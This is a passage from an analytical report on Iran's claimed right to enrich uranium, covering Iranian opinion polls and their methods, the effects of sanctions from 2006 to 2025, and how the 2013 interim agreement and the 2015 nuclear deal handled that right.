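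The participants also did not resemble the Iranian public. In the energy experiment, 83% were men, 76% had a degree, the average age was 30, and 44% lived abroad. This probably made sacred values look rarer than they were. Across both experiments, 15% of participants living in Iran held one, compared with 10% of those abroad, and the share rose to 18% in the more rural provinces.

The experiments asked about giving up nuclear energy rather than enrichment specifically, so someone who refused might still have been content with reactors running on Russian fuel. Every deal also had Israel give up its own nuclear programme, which nobody has offered Iran. Without a deal that left out this clause for comparison, the experiments cannot show whether equal treatment made a deal easier to accept.

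In later experiments, published in 2000, Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people who called a value untradeable often softened their position after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely. Some of the 14% might do the same if they were offered a real agreement. The Iranian experiments make it likely that a minority of Iranians in 2010, perhaps one in seven, would have told a researcher that no benefit could justify ending the nuclear energy programme. They are also moderate evidence that bribes and threats annoyed those people.

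### Two polls in the same autumn

The polls closest to the present dispute date from the months after the war of June 2025. The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), part of the University of Maryland, interviewed about 1,000 Iranians by telephone that September and October. Callers dialled random landline numbers in all 31 provinces and picked an adult at random in each household, according to Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025) in *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*. Half the people they tried to reach took part. The questionnaire and full results are in CISSM's *Iranian Public Opinion Soon after the Twelve-Day War* (2025).

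The Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a research foundation in the Netherlands, distributes online questionnaires through Psiphon, a program that Iranians use to get around internet censorship. Its report *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* summarises a survey of 30,372 people over five days that September, and *Attitudes on Foreign and Military Policies Related to the War* gives the full range of answers. GAMAAN surveyed again in June 2026, just after the American and Iranian presidents signed their memorandum. The public report on that survey, *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki 2026), contains no question about enrichment but has one about nuclear weapons.

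| Poll | Dates | Method | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISSM | 13–23 September and 11–13 October 2025 | Telephone, 1,002 people | "Permanently ending uranium enrichment in Iran", as an American demand in return for lifting sanctions | 75% unacceptable, 20% depends on other conditions, 3.5% acceptable |
| GAMAAN | 24–28 September 2025 | Online through Psiphon, 30,372 people | "To prevent another war, the Islamic Republic should stop enriching uranium" | 47% agree, 36% disagree, 18% no opinion |
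| Maleki | 20–27 June 2026 | Online, 97% through Psiphon, 31,450 people | "Iran should build nuclear weapons" | 27% agree, 59% disagree, 14% no opinion |

The two 2025 polls, by GAMAAN and CISSM, differ by nearly 40 points on the share of respondents who reject an end to enrichment. Events cannot explain the difference, because GAMAAN ran its survey between CISSM's two rounds of calls.

CISSM's and GAMAAN's results on nuclear weapons also differ, though less. In CISSM's poll, 51% wanted Iran to develop both atomic bombs and nuclear power, the first majority in the series, while 43% wanted only nuclear power and 4% wanted neither. In GAMAAN's September survey, 36% wanted Iran to build nuclear weapons. Rezaei, an Iranian official, estimated in November 2026 that about 70% of Iranians wanted a change in the country's nuclear doctrine, according to the Russian site Life.ru, but his estimate does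 not concern enrichment.

### How much the wording explains

The two enrichment questions describe different choices. CISSM's interviewers asked about ending enrichment permanently, as an American demand, in return for relief from sanctions. GAMAAN's statement doesn't mention the United States or specify how long Iran would stop, and it assumes that stopping would prevent a war. It also names "the Islamic Republic" as the party that would stop, while CISSM's wording refers to Iran. A patriotic opponent of the government could consistently agree with GAMAAN's statement and reject the deal CISSM described.

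CISSM's results show how much the word "permanently" can affect answers. Its interviewers asked the same respondents about several possible American demands in a single call.

| Demand, in return for lifting sanctions | Unacceptable | Depends | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and transparency like those of the 2015 deal, expiring after some years | 21% | 56% | 21% |
| The same limits, made permanent | 57% | 33% | 7% |
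| A permanent end to enrichment | 75% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Cutting the range of missiles from over 2,000 km to about 500 km | 83% | 12% | 2% |

The share of respondents who called the demand unacceptable rose 36 points when its expiry date was removed and nothing else changed. Neither fear nor sampling can explain the rise, since the respondents and interviewers were the same. The rise is nearly as large as the gap between the CISSM and GAMAAN results, so wording could have caused much of that gap, though this doesn't prove that it did.

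### Who answers through Psiphon

GAMAAN's raw samples differ greatly from Iran's population. In June 2026, 77% of respondents were men, against 52% of the literate population aged 15 and over, and 68% had been to university, against 26%. Only 5% lived in rural areas and 8% were under 30. Maleki corrects for this by weighting the answers, so that people from underrepresented groups count for more. The weighting is so heavy that the 31,450 answers carry about as much statistical information as 6,211 would in a balanced sample.

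Weighting by age, sex, education, province and type of settlement works only if the people who answered hold similar views to others in the same demographic groups. A young village woman who installs Psiphon and fills in a political questionnaire may be more hostile to the government than her neighbours. *Do Iranians Overwhelmingly Oppose the Regime?*, an article on Antiwar.com, argues that GAMAAN's method heavily oversamples dissidents for this reason.

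GAMAAN responds that dissidents are no longer the only people who use software to get around censorship. Maleki cites an Iranian university study in which 84% of internet users had some way around it. GAMAAN's weighted sample also comes close to other data on employment and health insurance. These checks suggest that the sample is representative on income and jobs, but they are less reassuring about its politics.

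A check on religion is harder to interpret. In face-to-face interviews for the World Values Survey in 2020, 69% of Iranians called religion very important in their lives. In GAMAAN's 2026 survey 22% did, although the two surveys roughly agreed about family, friends and work. The gap could mean that GAMAAN's sample is too secular, because secular people are drawn to Psiphon, or that Iranians exaggerate their piety to an interviewer at the door. Both are probably true to some extent, and views may also have changed in the six years between the surveys.

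Iran International objected in 2021 that landline polls leave out everyone who has only a mobile phone. CISSM tested the effect of this in early 2023 by reaching a quarter of its sample on mobiles. *Iranian Public Opinion in the Early Days of the Pezeshkian Administration* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025) reports that mobile and landline respondents differed significantly on only two questions in the survey. This largely answers the objection about landlines, but the most frightened people may still refuse to take part on any kind of phone.

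### How much fear explains

GAMAAN argues that telephone and face-to-face interviews cannot produce valid results in Iran, because people hide or change their views for fear of the state. *VPN Sampling*, a paper by its researchers, estimates the resulting error at up to 50 percentage points on sensitive questions. An error that large could easily explain the difference over enrichment.

CISSM tried to measure the problem with a list experiment. Interviewers read half the respondents a list of four groups, including neighbours and drug addicts, and asked how many they trusted, but not which ones. The other half heard the same list with "Authorities of the Islamic Republic" added. The averages were 1.35 and 1.79, and the difference of 0.44 implies that 44% trusted the authorities. A second list gave 47%. When asked directly later in the call, 51.5% said they trusted the authorities.

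Fear therefore seems to have added five to seven points to the share who, when asked directly, said they trusted the authorities. That means about one in nine of the people who distrusted the authorities claimed to trust them. If people misreported their views on enrichment at the same rate, the true share who found a permanent end unacceptable would be about 71% instead of 75%. It would be as low as GAMAAN's 36% only if six in ten of those who did not object had told the interviewer that they did.

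List experiments are imprecise, so this calculation could be off by about ten points in either direction. They also cannot account for people who hung up. Respondents may have felt that admitting they would accept an American demand was riskier than admitting they distrusted officials, especially just after a war in which the government was hunting for spies. Still, fear would have to be several times stronger on enrichment than on trust to explain the whole gap.

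In the CISSM poll, 22% of respondents said that Iranians are generally afraid to voice political opinions. Only 6% of this group said they trusted the authorities, yet 60% wanted Iran to rebuild or expand its nuclear programme, compared with 84% of the whole sample. People who are willing to tell an interviewer that they distrust the authorities have little reason to feign support for the programme.

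Iranians will also give unwelcome answers to pollsters much closer to the state. In October 2026 the newspaper Sing Tao Daily reported that two surveys linked to the Iranian establishment had found trust in political officials in single digits. CISSM had found much higher trust a year earlier. The killing of protesters in January 2026 and a second war came in between, and the questions may have differed, but the gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on CISSM's figures for trust.

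### What Iranians seem willing to trade

Both methods show considerable support for temporary limits. GAMAAN's *Uranium enrichment and sanctions* reports an October 2021 survey in which 55% thought it right to suspend enrichment to get sanctions lifted, and 27% preferred to continue despite them. In an October 2024 telephone survey, Gallagher and colleagues found that six in ten favoured stricter nuclear limits in return for full access to Iran's oil revenue. *Poll Shows Iranians Don’t Support Nuclear Enrichment* (Memarian, 2012) reports that even in a July 2012 poll on state television's website, 63% favoured suspending enrichment in exchange for a gradual lifting of sanctions. The broadcaster then took the poll down, which is more informative than the percentage because anyone could have voted.

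For more than a decade, telephone polls have found that Iranians firmly oppose losing the capability to enrich uranium. The University of Maryland's *Iranian Attitudes on Nuclear Negotiations* (2014) reported that in July of that year solid majorities would consider capping enrichment at 5% for an agreed period, but a large majority rejected dismantling half of Iran's centrifuges. Five years later, Bob's *75% of Iranians against ending nuke enrichment* reported almost exactly the same share opposed as CISSM found in 2025. Many Iranians, like their negotiators, apparently distinguish between using the centrifuges less and giving them up.

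But people can reject a permanent end to enrichment in a poll without holding it as a sacred value. CISSM offered its respondents one specific benefit, the lifting of sanctions, and many doubted they would ever receive it. 71% were not confident that Washington would keep its side of any agreement, and 75% believed that Trump had used the talks before the war to buy time for an attack. Most also insisted that any deal must bring a tangible improvement in living conditions (84%) and deliver benefits step by step as Iran made concessions (72%). These are the worries of people who are considering a trade and distrust the other side, because someone who would not trade the programme for anything would have no reason to care when the benefits arrived.

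The public may also be more flexible than Iran's leaders about where enrichment happens. In the same poll, 70% supported Iran joining a regional group whose members would renounce nuclear weapons, share enrichment facilities and inspect one another. But only 27% supported it strongly, and the pollsters did not specify whether the plants would be in Iran, the issue over which such proposals have tended to fail.

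GAMAAN's results set a rough lower limit on opposition to giving up enrichment. Even in a sample that probably leans against the government, and with a new war as the alternative, 29% strongly disagreed that Iran should stop enriching. Some of them may have doubted that stopping would prevent a war. Still, a government that gave up enrichment would anger many citizens, even if most of the country was relieved.

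Who those citizens are may matter as much as how many there are. Dehghani and colleagues found that people with a sacred value were more religious than other participants and more likely to prefer the Islamic Republic's official flag. They argued that a small group close to power can have a large influence, citing the Alawite minority that then ruled Syria. The Islamic Republic's committed supporters are also a minority, and Al-Shalchi (2026), in *Up to one-fifth of Iranians still support hardline rulers despite war*, puts them at no more than a fifth of the population. In GAMAAN's June 2026 survey, 62% of those who identified with the principles of the revolution and the Supreme Leader said the memorandum with Washington did not serve the Iranian people. Maleki suspects that some of them saw it as a compromise with the country that had killed Khamenei.

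## Did sanctions strengthen the claim?

*Sanctions and Nuclear Rollback*, a study of the Iranian case, sets out the usual reasoning behind sanctions, which is that a rational government will abandon a policy once the economic harm outweighs the benefits. Critics of the sanctions on Iran argue that they also made enrichment politically harder to give up, because a leader who did so under sanctions would look as if he had surrendered, and his rivals would say so.

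This argument is about how politically difficult it is for Iran to give up enrichment, which is separate from how sanctions affected its ability to enrich. A ban on selling special steel to Iran could slow centrifuge construction and still make it harder for a president to give the centrifuges up.

Some simple algebra keeps the claims apart. Let B be what enrichment is worth to the government, S what sanctions cost it, and P the political price of conceding. Let r be the share of the sanctions' cost that it expects to escape by conceding. It will concede when

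r × S > B + P

The usual theory is about S. Critics say sanctions also raise P and sometimes lower r. Even if they are right, sanctions could still work, because they backfire only if P grows faster than r × S.

### Proof of hostility

Iranian leaders most often say that punishment seems to confirm the West's wish to hold Iran back. In March 2011 Khamenei said the sanctions were meant to make Iranians protest against the Islamic Republic. Borszik (2014), in *International Sanctions against Iran under President Ahmadinejad*, reports that politicians of every faction shared this view, based partly on interviews in Tehran. Almost all the officials and academics interviewed for *When Coercion Backfires* (Mohseni-Cheraghlou, 2015) said Iranian policymakers thought the Americans must know that sanctions could not end enrichment. Many Iranian analysts therefore concluded that Washington was using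 the nuclear programme as a cover for some other aim.

The sanctions act that Congress passed in 2010 cited human rights, terrorism and the threat to Israel as well as the nuclear programme. An Iranian official could reasonably infer that many of the sanctions would remain even if Iran stopped enriching uranium, which means a low r in the formula.

*Sanctions and Postcolonial Statecraft in Iran* (2024) adds that governments under sanctions often gain legitimacy by presenting the sanctions as a continuation of colonial domination. Iranian leaders could draw on the story of Mossadegh and the oil boycott to do this.

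The suspicion is older than the nuclear sanctions, which weakens this explanation. When Barack Obama offered talks in a video message in March 2009, Khamenei answered that an iron hand might be hidden under the velvet glove. He cited 30 years of American sanctions as his reason. But a leader who sees both threats and friendly messages as hostile may not be responding much to either.

Polls have a similar problem. Loschky's *Most Iranians Say Sanctions Hurting Their Livelihoods* reports that in Gallup surveys from 2012 and 2013, 76% of Iranians who blamed foreigners for the sanctions wanted to continue the nuclear programme despite them, compared with 39% of those who blamed their own government. Resentment of foreigners may have increased support for the programme, or people who already disliked the government may have both blamed it for the sanctions and opposed its programme.

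### The price already paid

Heavy losses can make a programme harder to abandon, because ending it would mean admitting that they were for nothing. Khamenei said in June 2007 that a nation protecting its rights against bullies "must also pay a price". Araghchi later made the same appeal when he spoke of blood and sacrifice. Economists consider it a mistake to let past losses decide what to do next, but a politician who asked people to bear those losses has good reason not to raise this point.

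However, Iran was more flexible in 2013 than it had been for years, although its losses were greatest then and by this argument it should have been least flexible. One reason is that a new president can blame the old one. According to Borszik, from about 2012 Khamenei and his allies directed anger about the economy at Ahmadinejad, and conservatives accused his circle of causing the crisis deliberately. His successor could blame the losses on bad management and change course without calling the nuclear programme a mistake.

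### The people who wanted a compromise

Sanctions may also have weakened the Iranians who argued for a deal. Farhi, in Yaphe's collection, describes how this happened in 2006. While referral to the Security Council was only a threat, advocates of compromise could warn of it. After the referral they no longer could, and Hossein Shariatmadari, the editor of *Kayhan*, pointed out that he had predicted Iranian concessions and empty European promises. That October a parliamentary committee backed a bill to end Iran's voluntary acceptance of wider inspections.

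Borszik adds that American sanctions contributed to closer surveillance of possible opponents, and that the authorities justified suppressing the Green Movement by accusing it of working with Western enemies. But they could have made that accusation without any sanctions, and a government facing mass protests over an election hardly needed a foreign reason to suppress them.

The failure of the EU-3 talks had already weakened the moderates before any sanctions came in 2006. Seven years later, sanctions hurt the reputation of the hard-liners, who had promised that defiance would have few consequences. Sanctions seem to discredit whoever is in charge of policy when they hit, whether moderates or hard-liners.

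### Doing without foreign suppliers

If other countries refuse to sell something, being able to make it at home becomes more useful. Atomic Energy Organization officials told Iranian newspapers that they had decided in the 1990s to copy centrifuge parts because they could not buy them reliably abroad. Iran gave a similar reason for enriching to 20% in February 2010, after the fuel swap for the Tehran research reactor failed. Fouad Izadi, who had advised Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, told Borszik that 20% "was not really an Iranian goal". Khamenei said in August 2010 that sanctions had only "encouraged" Iran to do it.

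This is a fair account of why Iran learned to make certain things, but a weaker justification for large-scale enrichment. The UN resolutions exempted goods for light-water reactors, the type at Bushehr, so they did not cut off fuel for Iran's only nuclear power station. Iran itself had backed out of the swap.

### Sanctions and centrifuges from 2006 to 2013

Early UN and EU sanctions applied to people, companies and goods connected with the nuclear and missile programmes. From 2010, and especially from 2012, the United States and the EU targeted Iran's banks and oil.

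Mohseni-Cheraghlou explains that under an American law of December 2011, a foreign bank that did business with Iran's central bank could lose its access to the United States. The president could exempt the bank for 180 days if its home country had significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian oil, but he could renew the exemption only if the country reduced them again. A 2012 law kept the money that buyers owed Iran in accounts in their own countries, and Iran could spend most of it only on those countries' goods.

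The counts in the table come from inspection reports, including IAEA (2007) and IAEA (2011), and from summaries in Mohseni-Cheraghlou, Borszik and the Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities*. The 2009 figure is Iran's own.

| Year | Main new sanctions | Centrifuges installed | Highest enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | US: Iran Freedom Support Act (September). UN: Resolution 1737 (December) | Fewer than 20 at Natanz in February; one cascade of 164 in use by December | Up to 5% |
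| 2007 | EU: measures to apply 1737 (February). UN: Resolution 1747 (March) | 328 in Natanz's main plant in February, with another 328 nearly ready | Up to 5% |
| 2008–2009 | UN: Resolution 1803 (March 2008) | About 7,000 in April 2009 | Up to 5% |
| 2010 | UN: Resolution 1929 (June). US and EU: wider energy and banking sanctions (summer) | No count given here | About 20%, from February |
| 2011 | US: central bank sanctions (December) | 54 cascades at Natanz in November, 37 of them in use | About 20% |
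| 2012 | EU: oil embargo (July). US: limits on Iran's use of oil revenue (August) | 2,784 at Fordow in November, in addition to Natanz | About 20% |
| 2013 | US: shipping, energy and metals (January); car industry (June) | About 19,000 at both sites, some 10,000 of them in use | About 20% |

Mohseni-Cheraghlou calculates that each additional major sanction was associated with 912 more centrifuges at Natanz and another 883 kg of uranium enriched to about 5%. This shows, as he argues, that sanctions did not stop the programme. He also concedes that the causation may run the other way, with Iran's progress prompting the sanctions. The order of events supports this for some of the biggest steps. Iran resumed enrichment months before the first UN sanctions, and it reached 20% four months before Resolution 1929.

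A more basic problem is that both totals almost never fall. Any two totals that grow over the same seven years will be strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated.

Other factors also contributed to the expansion. Iran earned $531 billion from oil between 2005/06 and 2011/12, compared with $157 billion in Khatami's eight years as president, and Borszik thinks this income helped pay for the early expansion. Iran had also planned a large plant. Its design for one of the two halls at Natanz had room for 144 cascades of 164 centrifuges, or about 23,600 in total, and Iran had still not filled that hall by the end of 2013. Without sanctions, Iran might have installed just as many centrifuges, or more, because the parts would have been easier to buy.

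A more useful question is whether the programme sped up after sanctions became harsher. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Update Iran's Nuclear Program* gives average output of uranium enriched to about 3.5% as 56 kg a month in 2009, 83 kg in 2010 and 155 kg in the autumn of 2013. But by then output had been level for about a year, roughly since the EU's oil embargo began. Meanwhile, Iran kept installing centrifuges it did not use. At Fordow in November 2012, only 696 of the 2,784 centrifuges were enriching uranium.

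Centrifuges can be useful in a negotiation even when they sit idle. Trita Parsi argues in an article for the National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group he led, that Iran added centrifuges to change the United States' calculations, just as the United States was using sanctions to change Iran's. If he is right, sanctions caused part of the expansion, but Iran's motive was to gain leverage for a deal rather than a stronger attachment to enrichment.

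### Did people who felt the pain want to give in?

Mohseni-Cheraghlou used two telephone polls of Iranians, from 2009 and 2014, to test whether citizens who suffer under sanctions press their government to concede, as supporters of sanctions often hope. Both polls asked about a deal in which the sanctions would end and Iran would keep its nuclear energy programme but stop enriching uranium. Opposition to the deal rose from 55% to 62%, while the share who said that sanctions had hurt the economy a lot rose from 23% to more than 40%. Different organisations ran the polls, one calling from Istanbul and the other from Tehran, so the change of pollster may explain part of the rise in opposition.

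He then matched people who thought sanctions were hurting the economy with otherwise similar people who did not. In 2009 those who saw harm were 7 percentage points more willing to accept the deal, and in 2014 they were about 1 point less willing. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the margins of error were about 12 points, so the results are compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. They are evidence against the idea that economic harm makes most people want to concede, but they do not show that it made people less willing to concede.

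Attitudes toward the United States predicted the answers better. In 2009, the odds of accepting the deal were about 28% lower for each step up a four-point scale of belief that Washington wanted to weaken and divide the Islamic world. This result doesn't show where the distrust came from.

### The election of 2013

The 2013 presidential election is the best evidence that economic pressure could produce a more flexible government. By then, Iran's oil exports had fallen by about 60% since early 2012, according to Loschky, and inflation had risen from 12% in 2010 to roughly 30%. *Iranians Feel Bite of Sanctions, Blame U.S., Not Own Leaders* (Younis) reports that the currency lost 40% of its value in one week in October 2012. Even Khamenei, who had long said sanctions made Iran stronger, admitted in March 2013 that they had had an effect, though he also blamed the economy's dependence on oil.

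*Effectiveness of Economic Sanctions on Nuclear Non-proliferation* (Al-Hawatmeh, 2023) compares how two of the candidates, Rouhani and Qalibaf, explained the crisis in their speeches. Rouhani said that sanctions were the main cause of the damage and offered to negotiate flexibly. Qalibaf, now speaker of parliament, blamed mismanagement, said little about the nuclear talks and took a harder line on them. Rouhani won in the first round with 50.7% of the vote.

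Rouhani's voters had not necessarily turned against the nuclear programme. In a Gallup poll that ended on 6 June, eight days before the election, 85% of Iranians said sanctions had hurt their own livelihoods, and 68% still wanted to continue developing nuclear power. Rouhani offered a way to keep the programme and end the sanctions. He said during the campaign that centrifuges should spin, but people's lives should go on turning too.

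Sanctions were only one reason Rouhani won. Ahmadinejad's economic policies were unpopular in their own right, the conservative vote was split, and the only reformist candidate withdrew in Rouhani's favour. Policy had also begun to change before the election. American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in March 2013, and Borszik finds that sanctions had briefly led conservatives, centrists and reformists to agree that defiance needed revising. This strengthens the case for pressure, because it suggests that sanctions influenced the leadership as well as the voters.

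As president, Rouhani kept the claim and bargained over how Iran would exercise it. Between August and November 2013, Iran installed only four more of its basic centrifuges and no advanced ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*. About 10,000 centrifuges continued to enrich uranium during the negotiations.

This was awkward for some critics of sanctions. Earlier in 2013, NIAC's *Why Sanctions On Iran Aren't Working* had called it highly unlikely that Iran would yield. It summarised a study, based on more than 30 interviews with officials, analysts and businesspeople, which found that business leaders were lobbying for economic favours at home and not for changes to nuclear policy. In this view, sanctions had kept anyone from making a persuasive case for changing policy, but Rouhani made one within months. However, NIAC had also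 said that the West was not offering enough relief in return. The progress that autumn came once relief was on offer.

### Punishing a government that had made a deal

In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal and began restoring American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. Iran kept to those limits for another year while it looked for ways to save the agreement with Europe, Russia and China.

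*Maximum Pressure Hardened Iran Against* (2021) describes the new sanctions as almost twice as devastating as Obama's, and argues that they produced no comparable demand for compromise. The idea of engaging with the West had helped Rouhani win in 2013, but after 2018 it carried a stigma because Iran had tried it and lost the benefits anyway. In the formula's terms, S was higher than ever, but few Iranians could still believe that r was high.

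The article goes too far in saying that the sanctions had no clear objective. In May 2018, Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, published twelve demands, including an end to enrichment. But the list also covered missiles and most of Iran's regional policy, so Tehran had little reason to think that a nuclear concession alone would bring sanctions relief.

Conservatives won the parliamentary election of February 2020, after the Guardian Council had disqualified most of the reformists. That December the new parliament passed the law ordering enrichment to 20%. The law required Iran to produce at least 120 kg of this material a year and install more advanced centrifuges. It also required the government to end the extra inspections allowed under the 2015 deal unless oil and banking sanctions were lifted within about two months. Parliament acted days after the assassination of Fakhrizadeh, so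 sanctions cannot be the whole explanation, but the law's official title described it as a plan to lift sanctions.

The law made Iran's position more rigid, but it was also a bargaining move. According to *The Atomic Bomb is What States Make of it*, Iranian leaders stressed that the higher enrichment could end if the United States returned to the deal. But Rouhani needed parliament's consent to trade away what the law required, and in July 2021 he complained that the law had deprived his government of the chance to reach an agreement. Some of the damage was also hard to reverse. IAEA (2023) lists checks that Iran no longer allowed, including daily access to Natanz and Fordow and monitoring of centrifuges in storage.

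### The return of UN sanctions in 2025

According to TRT World, Iranian officials quietly explored delaying the September 2025 snapback of UN sanctions by 45 days in return for talks about the uranium enriched to 60%, while Tehran continued to reject zero enrichment as an illegitimate foreign demand.

The Stimson Center's *The Wall of Mistrust Grows Thicker Between the US and Iran* reports that Iran afterwards threatened to withhold cooperation from the IAEA. But Iran did not carry out its older threat to leave the NPT. The analyst Hamidreza Azizi told DW that Iran's leaders feared a rash move would give Israel or the United States a reason to attack.

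The effect of these sanctions on Iranian attitudes is nearly impossible to isolate, because they came three months after one war and five months before another, when American sanctions were already in force. But the attempt to postpone them shows that the threat could still bring an offer from Iran, even while its officials refused to compromise on enrichment itself.

### How much credit pressure deserves for the 2015 deal

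Assessments of the sanctions depend partly on when people made them. Brookings' *The Self-Limiting Success of Iran Sanctions*, published in 2011 before the oil embargo, concluded that sanctions had been costly for Iran but had not changed its leaders' view of their interests. Mohseni-Cheraghlou concluded in 2015 that coercion had failed to make Iran accept binding limits on its fuel cycle. Iran accepted some limits that July.

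Obama's officials credited sanctions with getting Iran to negotiate. Borszik partly agrees, since he thinks the oil and banking measures made further nuclear expansion too expensive and pushed Iran's factions towards talks. The Japan Times' *Sanctions alone didn't curb Iran's nuclear ambitions* (2016) instead attributes the deal to Rouhani's election and to a change in the American demand from "no enrichment" to "no bomb". These accounts can be combined, because sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to want a deal and the new American demand made possible one that Iranian politicians could defend.

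The evidence links sanctions to more rigid language about the right to enrich and, when relief was credible, to more willingness to bargain over its use. There is stronger evidence that sanctions caused the willingness to bargain, because the 2013 consensus formed while the economy was collapsing and politicians gave the collapse as the reason. The rigid language has many other sources, including failed talks, assassinations and war. The 2018 sanctions are the strongest case that sanctions hardened Iran's position, because they punished the government for the compromise that earlier sanctions had encouraged.

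Even the claim that sanctions brought Iran to bargain needs qualifying. In March 2005, before any UN sanctions, Iran offered the EU-3 a limited enrichment programme under inspection. Nobody knows whether it would have kept to such a deal, but it had fewer than 300 centrifuges in place that year and about 19,000 by 2013, when the six powers agreed to negotiate over limits.

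## How did the agreements of 2013 and 2015 handle the claimed right?

The negotiators did not state in either agreement whether Iran has a right to enrich uranium. They settled how much it would enrich, where and for how long. Each government then told its own public what these terms implied about the right.

### How Washington came to accept some enrichment

George W. Bush's administration wanted Iran to have no enrichment, and for years it refused to join talks until Iran suspended enrichment. Obama dropped that condition in 2009. In December 2010, Hillary Clinton told the BBC that Iran could someday enrich uranium, once it had shown it could do so responsibly.

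American diplomats still would not concede that Iran had a right to enrich uranium. In July 2012 officials from the two countries met secretly in Oman, and according to ThePrint the meeting failed because Iran insisted that the NPT gave it that right. The Americans answered that Iran's right was to import enriched uranium from other countries.

The secret channel became productive only after Obama sent Iran a message about enrichment. Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator, told Al-Monitor (2014) that the message was meant to inform Iran that "we are prepared to accept a limited enrichment program" as part of an otherwise acceptable deal.

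Iranian officials remember a larger concession. Ali Akbar Salehi, foreign minister at the time, recalled that Sultan Qaboos of Oman wrote to Ahmadinejad that the American representative had recognised Iran's right to enrich, and sent Obama a copy (RFE/RL). An adviser to Larijani, then speaker of parliament, mentioned a letter from John Kerry with the same message, and said that this letter, not sanctions, was the reason the talks began (MEMRI). William Burns, who led the American side in Oman, gives the opposite explanation in *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations*, saying that by early 2013 sanctions and isolation had given Washington considerable leverage.

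Both Iranians had a reason to show that Washington moved first. The Omanis, who wanted the talks to succeed, may also have turned an offer to tolerate enrichment into recognition of a right. Einhorn's version fits better with the fact that American officials kept refusing to recognise such a right afterwards.

### Two sentences in the interim agreement

Iran and the E3/EU+3 (the six powers, negotiating alongside the EU's foreign policy chief) reached an interim agreement, the *Joint Plan of Action*, on 24 November 2013. According to its preamble, Iran could "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy" once there was a final deal, as long as the use was peaceful and in line with the NPT. According to the next sentence, the deal would involve "a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits and transparency measures".

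The right and enrichment therefore appear in separate sentences. An Iranian official could treat the programme as Iran's way of enjoying the right. An American official could reply that a state needs nobody's permission to exercise a right, so a programme that depends on mutual agreement cannot be the exercise of one. That reply is not conclusive, because governments often agree to limit how they use rights they undoubtedly have.

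The last paragraph of the agreement was more helpful to Iran. Once the final deal had run its full term, the other parties would treat Iran's nuclear programme like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. Some of those members enrich uranium, and an editorial in *The Washington Post* complained that the powers had in effect agreed to indefinite Iranian enrichment. American officials could reply that, under the same text, no part of the final deal was agreed until all of it was.

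The wording also spared Iran the appearance of taking orders. The agreement lists Iran's concessions as "voluntary measures", and two of them begin "Iran announces that it will not". The concessions were still substantial. For six months, Iran would stop enriching above 5%, install no more centrifuges, dilute its 20% uranium or convert it to oxide, and let inspectors into Natanz and Fordow daily. In return, it got sanctions relief that American officials valued at $6 billion to $7 billion, according to The Iran Primer's *Geneva Deal II*.

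Foreign Minister Zarif had made this wording possible a few days earlier. VOA reported that he appeared to accept that the text did not have to guarantee the right explicitly.

### What each side announced

Kerry, by then secretary of state, told reporters in Geneva on 24 November, "This first step does not say that Iran has a right to enrichment," according to the U.S. State Department's *Secretary Kerry's Remarks After P5+1 Talks in Geneva* (2013). He added that there was no such right "within the four corners of the NPT" and that Iran could enrich in future only by mutual agreement.

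Zarif told a press conference in the same city that Iran's right to enrich "is officially recognized" (MEMRI). Rouhani said in a televised address in Tehran that world powers had recognised Iran's nuclear rights. He said "whoever wants can make his own interpretation of this right", but that the text clearly stated Iran would keep enriching (RFE/RL).

A reporter asked American officials about the contradiction in a briefing published by the White House. One official answered that the United States did not recognise a right to enrich and did not intend to. The official added that the next six months would show whether a final deal could include "some type of limited enrichment capability". Two days later, Iran's foreign ministry called the White House's summary of the agreement a "one-sided interpretation" (EA WorldView).

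Kerry was right about the wording, and Zarif's "officially recognized" went beyond it. But Rouhani was right that the centrifuges would keep running, and that mattered more than the wording to an audience that had heard for seven years that the Security Council wanted them stopped.

The US government made little effort to stop Iranian officials from describing the agreement their own way. In January 2014 Rouhani called it a "surrender" by the major powers. The White House spokesman, Jay Carney, said that such descriptions were meant for Iranians at home and that "it does not matter what they say, it matters what they do" (*Iran: White House rejects Rohani's 'surrender' claim*). The arrangement depended on this tolerance, but it also allowed opponents in each country to cite the other government's account as proof that their own had lost.

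### What Iran accepted in 2015

The final deal, E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), set numerical limits on the "mutually defined" programme. Most of the time limits ran from 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required first steps.

| Limit | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges enriching at Natanz | 10 years, to January 2026 | Slowed any dash to weapons-grade uranium |
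| Research with uranium on four advanced models only, without accumulating the product | 10 years, with looser rules after eight and a half | Delayed the introduction of faster machines |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years, to January 2031 | Left about a third of the work towards 90% undone |
| A stock of at most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level | 15 years | Left too little feed for one bomb |
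| No enrichment and no nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years | Took the mountain site out of use |
| Surveillance of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years, to January 2036 | Made a secret plant harder to equip |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years, to January 2041 | Made a secret plant harder to supply |
| No work on designing a nuclear explosive | No end date | Covered computer models, detonators and neutron sources |

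The research rules let Iran test one IR-5 machine and a cascade of up to ten IR-4s, but it could not test as many as 30 of its IR-6 or IR-8 machines until eight and a half years had passed. Welded pipes on the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades would remix the enriched and depleted gas, so engineers could learn how well a design worked without ending up with any enriched uranium.

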